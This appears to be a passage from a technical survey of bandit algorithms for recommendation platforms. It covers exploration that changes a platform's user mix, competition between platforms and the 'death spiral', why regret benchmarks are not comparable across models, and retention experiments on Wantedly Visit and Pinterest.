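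The optimal rate in the last row appears too high. If α is 2, the extra rounds after testing are proportional to n²/(n + k)² and add up to only about n. Balanced Exploration's regret would then be only slightly above order log T, which is below the published lower bound of (log T)².

Balanced Exploration requires only the horizon as input, and its regret bounds are slightly above the optimal rates in the table. A version that drops poor arms early achieves those rates, but it also requires α and each arm's initial popularity. In simulations with α = 1, random testing did about as badly as UCB. The version that drops arms was sensitive to its settings, while plain Balanced Exploration was more robust.

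Balanced Exploration reduces regret partly by changing who uses the platform. Half of the first users like arm 2, but almost none of the later ones do. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) studies a platform that deliberately shifts its mix of users. The platform sees each arriving user's type and chooses arms to maximize one type's share of users.

### When users can choose another platform

Users who dislike a recommendation may go to a competitor, which then gets their visits and their data. *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) models two platforms that face the same arms. Each chooses a bandit algorithm before the first user arrives and tries to attract as many users as possible. Users arrive one at a time, choose a platform and leave after one recommendation. Each platform sees only its own users' outcomes. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) combines theoretical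 results on this model with simulations.

In the theoretical model, users know both algorithms and when they themselves arrive, but not what happened to earlier users. Whether better exploration wins depends on how they choose:

- **Always the platform with the higher expected reward.** Both platforms should use a greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm that looks best. Suppose two arms have expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, and one platform would test the second arm on its first user. That user goes to the greedy rival, and so does everyone after. The rival can only improve with more data, while the explorer gets no data and so cannot improve.
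- **The same rule, but with some users choosing at random.** These users give the explorer data even when it looks worse. An algorithm that learns sufficiently faster eventually attracts everyone who does not choose at random.
- **A probability that rises smoothly with the difference in expected reward.** A better algorithm wins under weaker conditions, but its lead may be small. If both platforms learn well, each gets about half the users.

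The advantage under the second rule can take a long time to appear. Suppose expected regret per user falls as n^(−1/2) for one algorithm and as n^(−1/3) for the other, where n is the number of users served. Ignoring constants, the theorem's condition holds only after about four million users if 10% of users choose at random, and after about 500,000 if 20% do. A platform can also beat any exploring algorithm by copying it and mixing in some greedy choices, even though the copy may learn more slowly, so there is often no equilibrium in which each platform commits to a single algorithm.

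The simulations let users see how well each platform has done. They choose the one with the higher average reward over its last 100 users. There are ten arms and 2,000 users, and each platform first serves some users without competition. The table gives the market share of a platform that uses Thompson sampling against a greedy one:

| Mean rewards of the arms | 20 initial users each | 250 | 500 |
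|---|---|---|---|
| Often close to 0 or 1 | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One arm at 0.7, the rest at 0.5 | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Exploration hurts a platform's reputation most when some arms are very bad. In the last row, no arm is much worse than the others, so exploring wins even with a short start. In the first row, with 20 initial users, one platform got every user after about user 68, on average. Aridor and colleagues call this a death spiral because a platform that loses users also loses the data it needs to improve.

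Letting 10% of users choose at random also helped the explorer in the first row. With 20 initial users, its share rose to 43% after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000, whereas without random users it stayed near 30%.

A head start also gives a platform reason to explore, because users have nowhere else to go while it learns. With arms like those in the first row and a lead of 200 users, Thompson sampling was the best choice for the established platform, and a greedy entrant got only 12% of users. The entrant got 15% when the established platform kept its early data but not its reputation, and 34% when it kept only its reputation, so the data helped the established platform more than the reputation did.

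### Why the regret figures cannot be compared

These models use different benchmarks, and T does not always count the same thing.

| Model | What T counts | Benchmark | What the benchmark leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's open system | Rounds | Best arm for the agents present | Rewards from agents who were driven away |
| Departing bandits | Users | Best policy for a whole stay, without knowing the user's type | Effects on who arrives |
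| Positive externalities | Users, with one visit each | Always using the best arm, with the audience this attracts | Users who like only other arms and stop coming |
| Competing platforms | Users shared by both platforms | Best arm for every user | Users who want neither platform |

The same behaviour can have no regret under one benchmark and linear regret under another. Suppose the platform in Shah and colleagues' example now attracts only people who like arm 2. Using arm 2 is the best choice for them, so it adds nothing to dynamic regret. But always using arm 1 from the start would have attracted a different audience and earned about 0.2 more per round, so regret against that policy grows linearly.

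Even equal regrets may not be comparable. A million users of the news site would receive about 20 million article recommendations and click on about ten million of them, so a regret of 1,000 would be a loss of 0.01%. In Shah and colleagues' example, a million users bring at most about 500,000 in reward, so the same regret would be a loss of 0.2%. When platforms compete, regret measures the loss to users, but each platform cares about its market share.

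### Measured effects on users who leave

Few experiments have measured whether changing recommendations keeps users from leaving. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) tested this on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service where recruiters see a ranked list of candidates and can message them. The existing system ranked candidates by how likely they were to match, so popular candidates got most of the attention. Users with few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while further matches made little difference to those who already had several.

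The new ranking boosted users who had recently received fewer than three messages and had a reasonable chance of matching. The boost was smaller for users who already appeared near the top of many lists. This is the opposite of the best policy in Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, which gave up on the users who were harder to satisfy.

The experiment ran for four weeks in November and December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. Ute and colleagues counted a previously active user as having left if they did not log in during those weeks. The odds of leaving were 4.3% lower with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). The result is compatible with anything from a reduction in the odds of about 10% to an increase of about 1%. If 20% of users would otherwise have left, the estimated effect would lower that to 19.3%. The experiment found no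 evidence that more companies left.

The experiment randomly assigned recruiters, not users, to the two groups, so many users appeared in both groups' lists. This overlap could have hidden part of the effect. Among the roughly 12,600 users who appeared in only one group's lists, the estimated reduction was 5.2%, which was also not significant. The link between few matches and leaving may not be causal, since people who are losing interest in finding a new job may attract fewer messages and also stop logging in.

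*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a much larger test on Pinterest, where users save images called Pins. The experiment ran for two months with about 12 million users in each group. Recommendations designed to bring people back to their saved Pins raised clicks on those return visits by 0.95% to 1.42%. Users who were already staying could account for all of this increase, so it does not show that fewer people left.
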